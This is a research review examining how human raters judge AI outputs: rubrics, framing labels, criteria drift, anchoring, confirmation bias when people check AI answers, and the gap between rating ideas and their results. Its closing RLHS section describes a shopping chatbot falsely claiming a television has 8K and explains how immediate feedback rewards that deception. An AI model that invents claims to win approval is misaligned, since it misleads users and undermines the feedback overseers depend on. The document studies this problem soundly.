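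The result for names doesn't prove that a rubric prevents racial bias. Quinn's 4.7-point gap is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be less than 0.1 points on Reibel's scale. With 219 educators, the margin of error around the difference between Jake and Jamal is about 0.2 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a gap like Quinn's. It also can't show whether the rubric reduced the effect of the profiles, since nobody graded without a rubric.

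Framing may affect ratings more when a criterion is vague. Compared with a negative profile, a positive one multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 1.8 for the thesis, 2.0 for the evidence and 3.5 for sophistication. Sophistication is the vaguest of the three, because readers judge it largely by impression, whereas they can point to a thesis or a piece of evidence. But the estimates are imprecise, and chance could easily explain the differences between them.

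A rubric can thus contain criteria as vague as the scale it replaces, such as "mastery". Reibel gave the educators no training and no shared definition of mastery. Only about half of them had used such a rubric before, and many taught subjects other than English. Quinn's teachers had no training either, but their rubric required less interpretation. The frames also differed, since Quinn's was a brother's name, a subtle clue that teachers may want to ignore, whereas Reibel's was a profile of earlier work, which looks like relevant information.

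### Choosing criteria before seeing the candidates

Suppose a rater admires one laboratory and is comparing its plan with a rival's. One plan scores 5 for statistics and 2 for feasibility, and the other scores 2 for statistics and 5 for feasibility. If she gives statistics 70% of the weight, the first plan wins by 4.1 to 2.9. If she gives feasibility 70%, the second wins by the same margin. She can therefore score both plans fairly on both criteria and still make her favourite laboratory win by choosing the weights afterwards. She may not notice that she is doing this, because either weighting sounds reasonable.

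In 2005, Uhlmann and Cohen ran hiring experiments for jobs including police chief. Participants decided that the job required whatever strengths the male applicant happened to have, though they did not see the male and female applicants as having different strengths. The discrimination disappeared when participants had to commit to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

Hiring discrimination may vary across samples and decades. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), including Uhlmann, describe efforts to re-examine gender discrimination in hiring decisions and argue that replications should test several theories as well as repeat the original study. But the arithmetic of the two plans doesn't depend on gender. Any rater who chooses the weights after learning which output she is supposed to admire can choose weights that favor it.

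Committing in advance prevents this, but ratings can still go wrong in other ways. A rater with fixed weights can still score the admired laboratory's statistics too generously, as Reibel's educators may have done when they judged sophistication. She can also commit to bad criteria. If her criteria for the two tutoring plans omit the comparison between tutored and untutored pupils, sticking to them will keep her from using the one observation that should decide the matter.

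### Finding the criteria by grading

People often can't say what they want from an output until they have read a few. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), researchers watched nine experienced programmers use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for AI outputs, turns them into automatic checks, and compares those checks with the user's own thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades. The outputs were lists of names and other entities that an AI model had extracted from tweets.

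Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading, which the researchers call criteria drift. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants, for example, began by failing any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant had to work out whether "no hashtags" meant leaving out a company named in a hashtag or just removing the symbol. The participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

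Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade some first to find out what their criteria were. Two graded before choosing criteria and found it very useful. Others regretted not doing so, and one said the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples first.

Sticking to an early standard also made some grades less faithful to the rater's own judgement. To stay consistent with earlier grades, one participant twice gave an output a bad grade without believing that it was bad. Raters who commit to fixed criteria are meant to be consistent in this way.

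But criteria drift isn't always learning. The participants may have changed "all" to "most" because they realised their first rule was too strict, or because they got used to a mediocre system and lowered their standards. The researchers suspect that the criteria might never settle, because people adapt them to the outputs they're grading. Drift can also put outputs in the wrong order, since an early output that failed the strict rule may be better than a later one that passed the loose rule. The researchers compare this to the way teachers often update a rubric as they grade, and suggest that reassessing the earlier outputs could make grades more accurate and consistent. They had no answer key, so we don't know whether the revised criteria helped anyone recognise good outputs.

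Later work shows that reading the texts to be scored can lead people to both useful and doubtful criteria. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), participants adjusted the criteria that an AI system used to score texts such as student essays and medical cases. One participant had a criterion for blood loss and improved it by adding the patient's age, after noticing from the cases that losing blood is more dangerous for children than for adults. Another added criteria for opening hooks and grammatical errors because they seemed to matter in some of the essays. These may be worth scoring, but they are also the surface features that readers are most likely to notice.

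How much is lost by fixing criteria early may depend on who writes them. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria for three tasks, first after reading only the request to the AI system and then after reading its output. Five AI models did the same. The experts often wrote criteria about facts and possible misconceptions from the request alone, while lay users focused more on presentation and ease of use. After reading the outputs, the experts added criteria in response to errors and the lay users in response to gaps. The AI models did neither.

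The three groups' criteria also became more alike after they read the outputs, because everyone started writing about features of those outputs. Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria can overfit to a flawed output in this way, and are most concerned about criteria written by AI models. Plan B shows how this might happen with people. A lay rater who reads it will find a lot to say about statistics and procedure, but nothing in it will prompt her to add a criterion about regression to the mean, which a statistician could have written before either plan existed.

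These findings conflict with Uhlmann and Cohen's less than they seem to. Their participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender, whereas people in the later studies discovered their criteria by reading the outputs. A rater can do both by reading a sample of plans without labels, revising her criteria, settling on a final version, and only then scoring a new set of plans. The sample would have to include plans from every system in the comparison, or the criteria might fit one system's usual output. This wouldn't help if she recognised the systems from their style. None of the three studies of changing criteria varied a label to test whether the criteria drifted towards a favoured source.

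### Less framing, less detection

Quinn's rubric covers only how well a child recounts an event. Suppose two boys give the same details about a weekend, one in clear, funny sentences and the other in sentences that are hard to follow. A teacher who follows the rubric closely should give them the same score. This makes it harder for her to favour one boy because of his brother's name, but also to notice that one of them writes better.

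A shorter scale can do the same thing, because coarse scales lose information. If removing the 10 stops students from calling a man brilliant without good reason, it also stops them from recognising a lecturer who is brilliant. Neither Quinn nor Rivera and Tilcsik could measure this loss, because each experiment used a single text. They could show whether a name changed the text's rating, but not whether a better text would have been rated higher.

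The earlier model of rating errors shows how large the loss can be. Suppose that nine raters score two outputs whose true qualities differ by 0.5, that the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1, and that a prestigious label adds a fixed amount to one output's scores. Here are three invented designs, with the chance that the panel gives the better output the higher average:

| Design | Difference raters perceive | Points added by the label | Label on the worse output | Label on the better output |
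| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague overall score | 0.5 | 0.3 | 66% | 96% |
| Narrow rubric that misses most of the difference | 0.1 | 0 | 58% | 58% |
| Rubric that covers the difference | 0.5 | 0.1 | 80% | 90% |

The narrow rubric removes the framing effect completely but still does worse than the vague score, even when the label favours the worse output. To match the vague score in that case, the rubric would have to preserve 40% of the difference in quality. If the label is equally likely to be on either output, the rubric would have to preserve about 83%, because the vague score does very well when the label favours the better output.

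A researcher who measured only the framing effect would rank the narrow rubric first. The third design is better for almost any purpose, but the researcher needs outputs of known quality to tell it apart from the second. The second is also easier to produce by accident when outputs are hard to assess, because criteria that raters can apply consistently tend to cover things any rater can see.

No experiment on AI outputs seems to have tested this trade-off with human raters. The labelling experiments changed the supposed author of an essay or a piece of advice but gave everyone the same rating task. The three studies of changing criteria did not vary the label. Quinn, Reibel, and Rivera and Tilcsik varied what raters knew about the writer or lecturer, but none used AI outputs. A direct test would have to vary the label, the criteria or scale, and the true quality of the outputs together, with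 enough raters to estimate how each changes the effect of the others.

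## What changes when raters learn something before or after judging

Whoever sets up a rating task also decides when raters learn facts about what they are judging. Suppose a rater is about to judge plan B and doesn't know that a famous laboratory's system wrote it, or that regression to the mean would make its result misleading. She could learn either fact before she reads the plan, after she has scored it, or never. The experiments on source labels mostly compared one label with another, or with no label, and didn't vary when raters saw the label.

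### Three orders

| Order | What can affect the final score |
| --- | --- |
| Information, then reading and judgement | Altered reading, selective search, deference |
| Judgement, then information, then a chance to revise | Anchoring on the first score, deference, and selective search if the rater goes back to the text |
| Judgement only | None of these, but the rater also gets no help from the information |

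If the rater sees the label first, she may read the plan differently. A vague sentence may seem subtle if she thinks a famous laboratory's system wrote it, and careless if she doesn't. She may also look for strengths and stop once she has found some. Or she may give plan B a high score because she assumes the laboratory knows what it is doing, even though the text impressed her no more than it would have without the label.

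If a rater judges an output before seeing its label, the label can't affect her first reading. But because she has already given a score, she may adjust it too little when she learns something new.

A perfectly sensible rater would end up with the same score in either order. In the earlier example of a hard-to-judge plan, a label justified a rating of 6.2 instead of 5.4, whether the rater saw it before or after scoring the plan. A rater who anchors on her first score might move only halfway, to 5.8.

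Anchoring on a first score may limit the influence of labels seen later, but it limits the correction of mistakes just as much. Suppose a rater gives plan A a 5 and plan B an 8, then learns about regression to the mean and should lower plan B to 3. If she moves only halfway, plan B ends at 5.5 and still ranks above plan A. Whether anchoring helps therefore depends on whether the later information should affect the score.

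Organisers can partly avoid this problem by keeping the scores a rater gives before and after seeing the label. The label can't influence the first score, and the difference between the two measures how much it changed the rater's judgement.

### Before and after a taste

*Try it, you'll like it* (Lee, Frederick and Ariely, 2006) tested whether the timing of information about a beer affects people's preferences. Customers in a pub compared ordinary beer with "MIT brew", the same beer plus a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group never learned about the vinegar, another learned about it before tasting, and a third learned immediately after tasting but before saying which beer they preferred. Learning about the vinegar significantly reduced people's preference for MIT brew only when they learned before tasting.

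The last two groups knew the same facts when they chose. If people had just counted vinegar as a mark against the beer, or reinterpreted their memory of the taste, learning about it after tasting should have affected their choices about as much as learning about it before. Lee and colleagues therefore think that knowing about the vinegar beforehand changed the experience of drinking the beer.

Williams (2007), in *The Effects of Expectations on Perception*, is not convinced that being told about the vinegar directly changed how the beer tasted. People who expect vinegar may instead pay less attention to the flavour, by swallowing quickly or trying not to notice it. His own experiment, with full-strength and diluted lemonade, supported the beer result only very weakly, and only for men. In a pilot, many people blurted out which drink they preferred before he could give them the information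 meant to come after tasting, so he stopped telling them in advance what he would ask.

Scientific American's *Grape Expectations* describes a similar experiment with a wine that the critic Robert Parker had given 92 points out of 100. Some people heard that it had scored 92 and others that it had scored 72, either before tasting or between tasting and rating. People who heard the low score before tasting rated the wine lower than those who heard the high one. Hearing the score after tasting made no such difference.

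A rater who learns about regression to the mean after reading a research plan can reread the plan, whereas a drinker can't taste the same sip of beer again. Late information could therefore affect ratings of plans more than ratings of beer, if raters do reread.

Information that changes how raters read can also improve their reading. There may be no right answer about how much someone should enjoy beer with vinegar in it, but plan B has a flaw whether or not anyone notices. A rater who gets a criterion about comparison groups beforehand will probably read the plan better. If the drink experiments apply to rating AI outputs at all, they suggest giving raters criteria before they read and source labels afterwards, if ever.

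The drink experiments may understate the effect on hard-to-assess outputs. Williams describes a theory by Wilson and Klaaren that people rely on their expectations instead of paying close attention. The theory predicts that they do this more when the true nature of a thing is hard to perceive. A few experiments fit this prediction, including one in which people who were more familiar with a film clip were less affected by what they had heard about it. But Williams notes that people who perceive something easily may also start with different expectations.

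### Revising a first score

Reviewers at computer science conferences usually score a paper before reading the authors' reply. They may then change their scores, but most don't. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen et al., 2023) collects figures showing that reviewers changed fewer than 10% of scores at one large conference in 2016 and 13% at another in 2018. Reviewers may be anchoring on their first scores, or the replies may not be very good.

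To separate these explanations, Liu and colleagues needed a correction that clearly improved a paper. They invented a paper about a tool for flagging untrustworthy products on shopping websites and asked 108 researchers to review it, all doctoral students or PhDs with a recent publication in a computing field. Half, the control group, saw the main result as an animated figure in which the tool raised a score by 0.4 on a five-point scale. The other half saw the animation stuck on its first frame, which showed an improvement of only 0.02.

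After a reviewer in the second group had submitted the review, the experimenter pretended to be surprised that she hadn't seen an animation, asked her to reload the page, and invited her to revise anything she liked. The apparent technical fault gave reviewers no reason to punish the authors for a mistake. Without anchoring, then, the revised scores should have matched those of the control group:

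| Average score | Frozen figure, first score | Frozen figure, revised score | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation (how well the evidence supports the conclusions), 1 to 4 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Overall, 1 to 10 | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |

The researchers compared the groups with a statistic called A, the chance that a randomly chosen control score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other group, counting ties as half. Before the correction, A was 0.64 for evaluation (p = 0.0096) and 0.59 for the overall score (p = 0.058), so the frozen figure made the paper look worse. After the correction, A was 0.49 for evaluation and 0.50 for the overall score (p = 0.61 for both), so the researchers found no significant evidence of anchoring.

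The trial could have missed a lot of anchoring on the overall score. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores, with 54 reviewers in each group, suggests that a difference had to be at least 0.7 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. First scores differed from control scores by only 0.52 points, so even if every reviewer had kept their first score after the correction, the trial would have had only about an even chance of finding a significant difference. The 0.52-point difference itself narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold.

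Liu and colleagues had planned to detect a difference of 0.25 points, and they note that the scores varied more than those from the real conference they had used for planning. The extra variation can't be the whole explanation, because the same rough calculation with the conference's average variance still gives about 0.6 points.

The evaluation score is more informative. If reviewers had ignored the correction, A should have stayed near 0.64, but the 95% confidence interval after the correction runs from 0.38 to 0.59, so they evidently took the new figure into account. They may still have anchored somewhat, since the interval's upper limit of 0.59 would leave well over half of the original effect.

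Only 22 of the 54 reviewers changed their evaluation score and 15 changed their overall score, but the group's average scores rose to roughly match the control group's. A low rate of revision is therefore poor evidence of anchoring. Many reviewers may have had no reason to change their scores, because the better result still didn't move the paper into the next category. Some also said they couldn't tell whether even the larger improvement was important.

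This last complaint makes the trial slightly more relevant to hard-to-assess outputs, as does an exploratory comparison of reviewers by confidence. Among reviewers who felt at least fairly confident, revised and control scores both averaged 6.00. Among the less confident, revised scores averaged 5.62 and control scores 6.15. This gap would be expected if people anchor more when they find a paper hard to judge, but each group had only 13 less confident reviewers, and chance could easily have produced it.

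Plan B would test anchoring more severely than the trial did. A rater who learns about regression to the mean has to accept that she misjudged the plan, whereas the trial's reviewers had misunderstood nothing and only had to look at a better number. The rater may also have defended her score in front of colleagues, a pressure the trial deliberately left out.

### Other people's scores

The information raters receive after judging is often someone else's opinion. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues in which 47% of reviewers updated their scores after seeing scores attributed to fictitious reviewers. In the trial with the frozen figure, only 28% changed their overall score after seeing real new evidence.

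The two percentages of reviewers who changed their scores come from different tasks, and a large correction on one could correspond to a small disagreement on the other, so they don't show that colleagues' opinions move reviewers more than evidence does. They also don't show whether the changes made the scores better.

The invented scores carried no information about quality, but the reviewers couldn't know that. A reviewer who believes that a competent colleague gave a paper a 4 has reason to reconsider her 7. But when several reviewers adjust towards the same score, they can make the panel's average less precise. Suppose nine raters have equally noisy impressions, and each moves halfway towards the same earlier score, which is as noisy as one of their own. The noise in that score enters all nine ratings, so it doesn't average out. The panel's average is then only as precise as that of 3.6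 independent raters, though its members seem to agree more closely.

Raters don't always defer in this way. Liu and colleagues also mention a randomised trial at the ICML conference that tested for herding in discussions between reviewers and found no evidence of it. But studies of grant panels found that disagreement fell sharply after discussion.

An earlier number can influence people even when they know it is irrelevant. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Their estimates were about 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in AI raters. They gave eight models 20 fixed texts to score from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note that the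 text was a revision and had previously received a particular score. The researchers had picked that score at random, always below 4.

The note lowered average ratings for seven of the eight models, by 0.03 to 0.71 points. But in closer tests of a few models and tasks, changing which low score the note contained made relatively little difference. The effect therefore looks more like a reaction to the news that an earlier attempt had failed, similar to the effect of the rejection notice on novice peer reviewers, than like anchoring on a number. Because the note also gave the attempt number, Kapetanovic and colleagues can't isolate the effect of the score.

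### Checking an AI system's answer

A rater may also see an AI system's answer, either as the output she has to judge or as advice about it. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to an AI model while answering difficult questions did better than either people or the model alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, which suggested that people can find errors made by a system that knows more than they do.

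Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined Bowman's transcripts and found signs of a simpler strategy. On factual exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages, and each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of being right. The pattern also appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not in a different task about long stories.

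People may therefore have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never questions the model about its answers. If a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and the model is right on 75% of the others, together they get 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 85%. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows, and there is none for outputs that the person cannot judge at all.

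The correlation with message length doesn't prove that this happened. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong even if every message helped. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the simple strategy may explain some of the benefit.

### Arguments for both sides

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test, reported in the longer version of *Confirmation bias*. They recruited 192 people online and chose questions that few of them could answer. Each person got four questions with two possible answers each, covering contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had put the questions to an AI model beforehand and arranged them so that the model was right on exactly three of each person's four. They told people that the model was right most of the time but not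 always.

Everyone began by guessing and stating a probability for each answer. Half of the participants then read two arguments written by an AI model, one for each answer. After that, everybody could question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked before giving a final probability. (They spent about seven minutes on a typical question.)

| | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| First guesses, everyone | 0.55 |
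| Final answers, without the two arguments | 0.69 |
| Final answers, with the two arguments | 0.73 |
| The AI model alone | 0.75 |

Talking to the model helped people a great deal, but they would have done better by always accepting its first answer. Only the group without the arguments was significantly less accurate than the model alone, but the difference in benefit between the two groups wasn't significant. The confidence intervals are consistent with anything from a very small loss to an improvement of nearly ten points.

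The arguments seem to have made people more cautious about the model's answer. Between the first guess and the last, people's odds on that answer grew about fivefold without the arguments and about threefold with them. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments also made people more accurate on questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001), which matter most if the purpose is to catch an AI system's mistakes.

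The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so someone should repeat it before anyone relies on it. People who read both arguments also gave final probabilities that were further from the truth on average, apparently because they were less confident in a model that was usually right.

Across both groups, people correctly answered 72 (38%) of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong in advance. Not all of these successes came from good judgement, because in 20 of the 72 conversations the model supported the right answer this time and stuck to it. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. Looking for contradictions works on an inconsistent system, but it wouldn't work on one that is consistently wrong or hides its errors well.

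Reading arguments for both plans might help a rater judge plan B for a similar reason. If she reads only an argument for plan B, she has to think of the objection herself, whereas an argument for plan A might include it. As in a side-by-side comparison, she would still have to understand why the objection matters, and a fluent argument for plan B might persuade her that it doesn't.

### When research makes a wrong answer more convincing

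Seven minutes with a chatbot allows little checking, so Recchia and colleagues made their second experiment far more demanding. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers first stated a probability for each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer and explanation and stated their probabilities again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools and gave a third set of probabilities. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions.

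Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. The lists didn't improve final accuracy, which was 0.73 with them and 0.74 without. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. This difference disappeared among the next 39, who could earn a bonus for each correct answer. Experts examined the lists for the twelve questions that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

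More worryingly, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants' explanations in the conference version fit that description. One participant, who had settled on a wrong answer, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

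Growing more confident after failing to find a contradiction can be reasonable. Suppose a 20-minute search turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A rater who starts out 75% confident that an answer is right should rise to 83% if she finds nothing and fall to 27% if she finds a contradiction. When the answer is wrong, she may well search and update correctly and still become more confident that it is right.

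Averaged over many wrong answers, however, her confidence in this example would fall from 75% to about 60% after the search. Research should lower average confidence in wrong answers for anyone who judges correctly how much their findings prove (strictly, this holds for confidence measured in log odds, as the researchers measured it). Participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they probably gave too much weight to findings that agreed with GPT-4, or to finding nothing, unless the twelve questions happened to be unusually misleading.

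Seeing GPT-4's answer first may not be the cause, since a person with no legal training might misread the same web pages even without seeing the answer. Testing this would require a comparison with people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer.

Recchia and colleagues recruited ten people who worked without any AI answer, although they didn't assign them at random. The ten people's accuracy averaged 0.73, about the same as everyone else's, but their individual scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.12 compared with 0.04 in the group that saw only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten scored 0.90 and 0.88, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and another two did very badly.

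People who follow the same AI system will all score about as well as the system does, which would explain the narrow spread. It would also limit how much voting can improve accuracy. If everyone defers to the system, a vote among nine people is right 75% of the time, the same as one person. If nine unaided people were each right 73% of the time and made independent errors, their vote would be right about 93% of the time. Real errors aren't fully independent, so the true advantage would be smaller. Still, two groups with the same average accuracy may differ greatly in how accurate their pooled answers are.

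### Judging before the AI answers

An obvious precaution is to have raters commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Both of Recchia's experiments asked everyone for a first guess, so they can't show whether guessing first helped, but they do show that it doesn't prevent large changes of mind. In the first experiment, people initially assigned a probability of about 53% to the answer that the model favoured, and ended at about 81%. However, a first guess so close to even odds gave them little reason to stick to it.

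A rater who holds on to her first judgement can catch more of an AI system's errors and still be less accurate overall. Suppose a rater alone is right on 55% of two-choice questions, an AI system is right on 75%, and their errors are independent. If she always defers to the system, she is right 75% of the time but catches none of its errors. If she keeps her own answer in half of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, she catches about 28% of the system's errors, but her overall accuracy falls to 65%.

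She and the system disagree on 47.5% of questions, and the system is right in most of those cases. To beat the system with these numbers, she must be about two and a half times as likely to keep her answer when it is right as when it is wrong. Committing first would have to help her tell those cases apart. It might do so if it makes her work out reasons that she can compare with the system's explanation, rather than just guess.

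A fair test would randomly assign people to judge either before or after seeing the AI's answer, and would include enough wrong AI answers to report accuracy on them separately. It would also need to control the time people spend, because people who judge first have to think about the question twice, and any benefit might come from the extra thought.

Comparing existing experiments is a poor substitute for testing the effect of timing directly. In Shi and colleagues' work, people who saw an AI model's suggestions before choosing were right on only 21% of the items that the model got wrong on its own. The figure was 38% in Recchia's first experiment, where people guessed before seeing the model's answer. But Recchia's questions had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored 50%, and people could also question the model until it changed its answer.

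## How ratings change with delay, repetition and known results

Timing can also matter over longer periods than a single sitting. A rater who spends an hour on plan B instead of five minutes could be more likely to find the flaw. She could be more tired if it is the fortieth plan she reads that day instead of the first. If she scores it again months later, her standards could have shifted. If she scores it only after a school has run it and reported the result, she might learn something about the plan from the result or be misled by it.

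### Minutes per output and long sessions

With a fixed budget, doubling the time raters spend on each output halves the number of ratings, which is why UK AISI asks whether extra time is worthwhile. Under the earlier model of rating errors, doubling the time is worthwhile if it cuts the standard deviation of the noise by more than 29%, assuming it only makes raters less noisy. If it only helps them see more of the difference between two outputs, the difference they perceive has to grow by more than 41%.

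Neither is likely for outputs that raters can judge at a glance. But a rater who needs ten minutes to work out what happens to low scorers on a second test could at first see nothing wrong with plan B, then realize that its result would be worthless. She could also spend the ten minutes finding more reasons to like it. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, the freelancers researched each question for about 20 minutes and became more confident in the AI system's wrong answers.

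Fatigue could make ratings noisier and, under the weighting rule, could also make raters rely more on labels. But that prediction could easily fail, because a tired rater who doesn't notice that she is reading badly has no reason to rely on them more.

UK AISI points out that people who audit AI systems for rare failures would struggle to keep paying attention because nearly all the work they see would be fine. An auditor who has approved 200 sound plans may not read the next one carefully. Randomising the order of outputs for each rater keeps fatigue from biasing comparisons between systems, but it doesn't make tired raters more accurate.

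### The same idea, rated twice

In an experiment, 63 researchers from six departments of one university filled in two surveys some time apart, producing 7,938 ratings. Each survey presented seven research ideas in random order. The researchers scored every idea for overall quality, from 0 to 10, and on eight criteria such as originality and clarity. An AI system had written six of the ideas, and the experimenters made a new selection of these for the second survey. The seventh was a control idea from a published paper close to the researcher's field, and it stayed the same in both surveys.

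The control ideas' average overall score rose by 0.44 points, but this may be chance. Across eight ways of handling unusual scores, the rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points and the p-value from 0.036 to 0.226.

Individual researchers changed their minds more than the average suggests. The intraclass correlation between their first and second overall scores was between 0.59 and 0.74, again depending on the treatment of unusual scores. Such values are usually called moderate, but they may overstate how consistently the researchers judged quality. Each had only one control idea, so a rater who is lenient both times raises the correlation as much as one who recognises a good idea both times.

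A rater who becomes more generous towards everything can still rank two plans correctly if she scores them on the same day, but her drift distorts comparisons between scores from different months. The experimenters had used the first ratings to tune how the AI system chose ideas, and the newly chosen ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, which would have looked like progress without the control ideas. After subtracting each researcher's change on the control idea, the estimated improvement was −0.16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

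Regression to the mean can't easily explain the average rise, because the experimenters picked the control ideas before anyone had rated them and so couldn't have selected ones that scored badly in the first survey. It probably explains some individual changes, since a researcher who gave an unusually low score the first time would tend to give a higher one the second time.

Familiarity is harder to rule out. The researchers had already read the control idea once, which may have made it easier to follow. They had also practised with the survey, they saw the idea next to different AI-written ones, and some may have read new work in their field. The design can't separate these explanations. Another 24 people, none of them faculty, saw all seven ideas unchanged in both surveys, and their ratings rose by a non-significant 0.13 points. Repetition alone may therefore have little effect, but the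 confidence interval (−0.24 to 0.51) includes the 0.44-point rise.

The importance of each criterion to the researchers' overall ratings did not change significantly, so their priorities seem to have been steadier than their scores. The experimenters also found no significant link between the change in a control idea's score and its position in the survey or the time of day. But the survey took only 20 to 30 minutes, so this finding is little help in predicting how raters would score their fortieth plan of the day.

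### Research ideas before and after execution

When a rater gives the same idea a 5 and later a 7, you can't tell from the scores alone which was closer to the truth. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had a better check because they paid 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher was given a random idea from their preferred topics. All the ideas were new ways of prompting AI language models. Human experts had written 19 of them, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24.

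The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing who had written the ideas. In an earlier study, 79 experts, some of whom also reviewed the finished projects, had scored the bare ideas blind on a similar form. These were the average scores, from 1 to 10:

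| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on every measure, while the human ideas changed noticeably only on the overall score. Harsher reviewing in the later round is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it should have lowered the human ideas' scores as much.

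The early effectiveness score was a forecast. Reviewers expected the AI ideas to work better than the human ones by 1.17 points, and after the experiments reviewers rated them 0.66 points worse. The reversal is not statistically significant when each idea counts once (p = 0.27), so human ideas may not really be better. What disappeared was the AI ideas' early lead. (Human ideas do come out significantly ahead on most measures if all 181 reviews count separately, but four or five reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence about AI and human ideas in general.)

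Early scores also poorly predicted which ideas within each group would do well. For overall scores, the correlation between early and late ratings was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. For effectiveness, it was 0.17 and 0.02. With so few ideas, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.4 to be statistically significant, so early ratings may have had some predictive value that the study missed. Noise in the scores also lowers the measured correlation. If half the variation in each set of scores were noise, the correlation would be only 0.5 even if reviewers perceived the same true quality both times.

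Reviewers' comments help explain the gap. Before execution, reviewers often assumed the method would work. One found an idea's success "pretty hard to predict" but thought it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. A score given on that assumption measures how valuable the idea would be if it worked, not how likely it is to work. A rating form could ask about value and likelihood of success separately.

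After execution, reviewers noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements, which the early reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. Some of these flaws were probably visible from the start. One AI idea, for example, relied partly on a dataset that did not exist. A criterion such as "the data and comparison methods exist and suit the question" might have helped reviewers catch that before anyone spent 100 hours on the project.

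Other problems arose because the ideas had to be carried out within a budget. One AI idea included a study with native speakers of several languages, which an early reviewer called a possible major contribution. The person who carried out the idea used AI raters instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six of the AI ideas and none of the human ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but Si and colleagues found much the same gap when they excluded those six.

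People also spent more time carrying out the human ideas, an average of 113 hours compared with 94 for the AI ideas. This might explain part of the difference, although reviewers scored the two groups almost equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, which matters more for the comparison of human and AI ideas than for the finding that experts could not foresee the results.

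### Feedback after simulated results

Few developers can wait three months for a rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suggest simulating the consequences of an AI system's advice and showing them to raters before asking for feedback.

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. Liang and colleagues' measure of true utility is −1 if she buys a product that lacks the required feature and 0 if she buys nothing. If she buys a suitable product, her utility is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by what she paid, so it is at most 1. A chatbot falsely claims that one television has 8K. If she is 90% sure that this is true and thinks the price is the best available, she expects a utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying it. With an honest chatbot she would buy nothing and get 0. The false claim therefore gets better feedback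 than the honest answer if she rates the chatbot straight away, but worse feedback if she rates it after discovering that the television lacks 8K, when her utility is −1.

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulated result can help even if it is inaccurate, because the simulator doesn't use the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. But an inaccurate enough simulation can still reward bad advice. If the television had 8K resolution in 60% of simulated runs, buying it would have an average utility of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and lying would again score higher than telling the truth.

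The training experiments used only AI models. Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper, simulated the results and gave the feedback, while smaller models were trained as shopping assistants. Training on feedback given straight after the conversation raised simulated satisfaction but lowered true utility, while training on feedback given after the simulated results raised both. The same pattern appeared for restaurant recommendations and course advice, again with simulated users.

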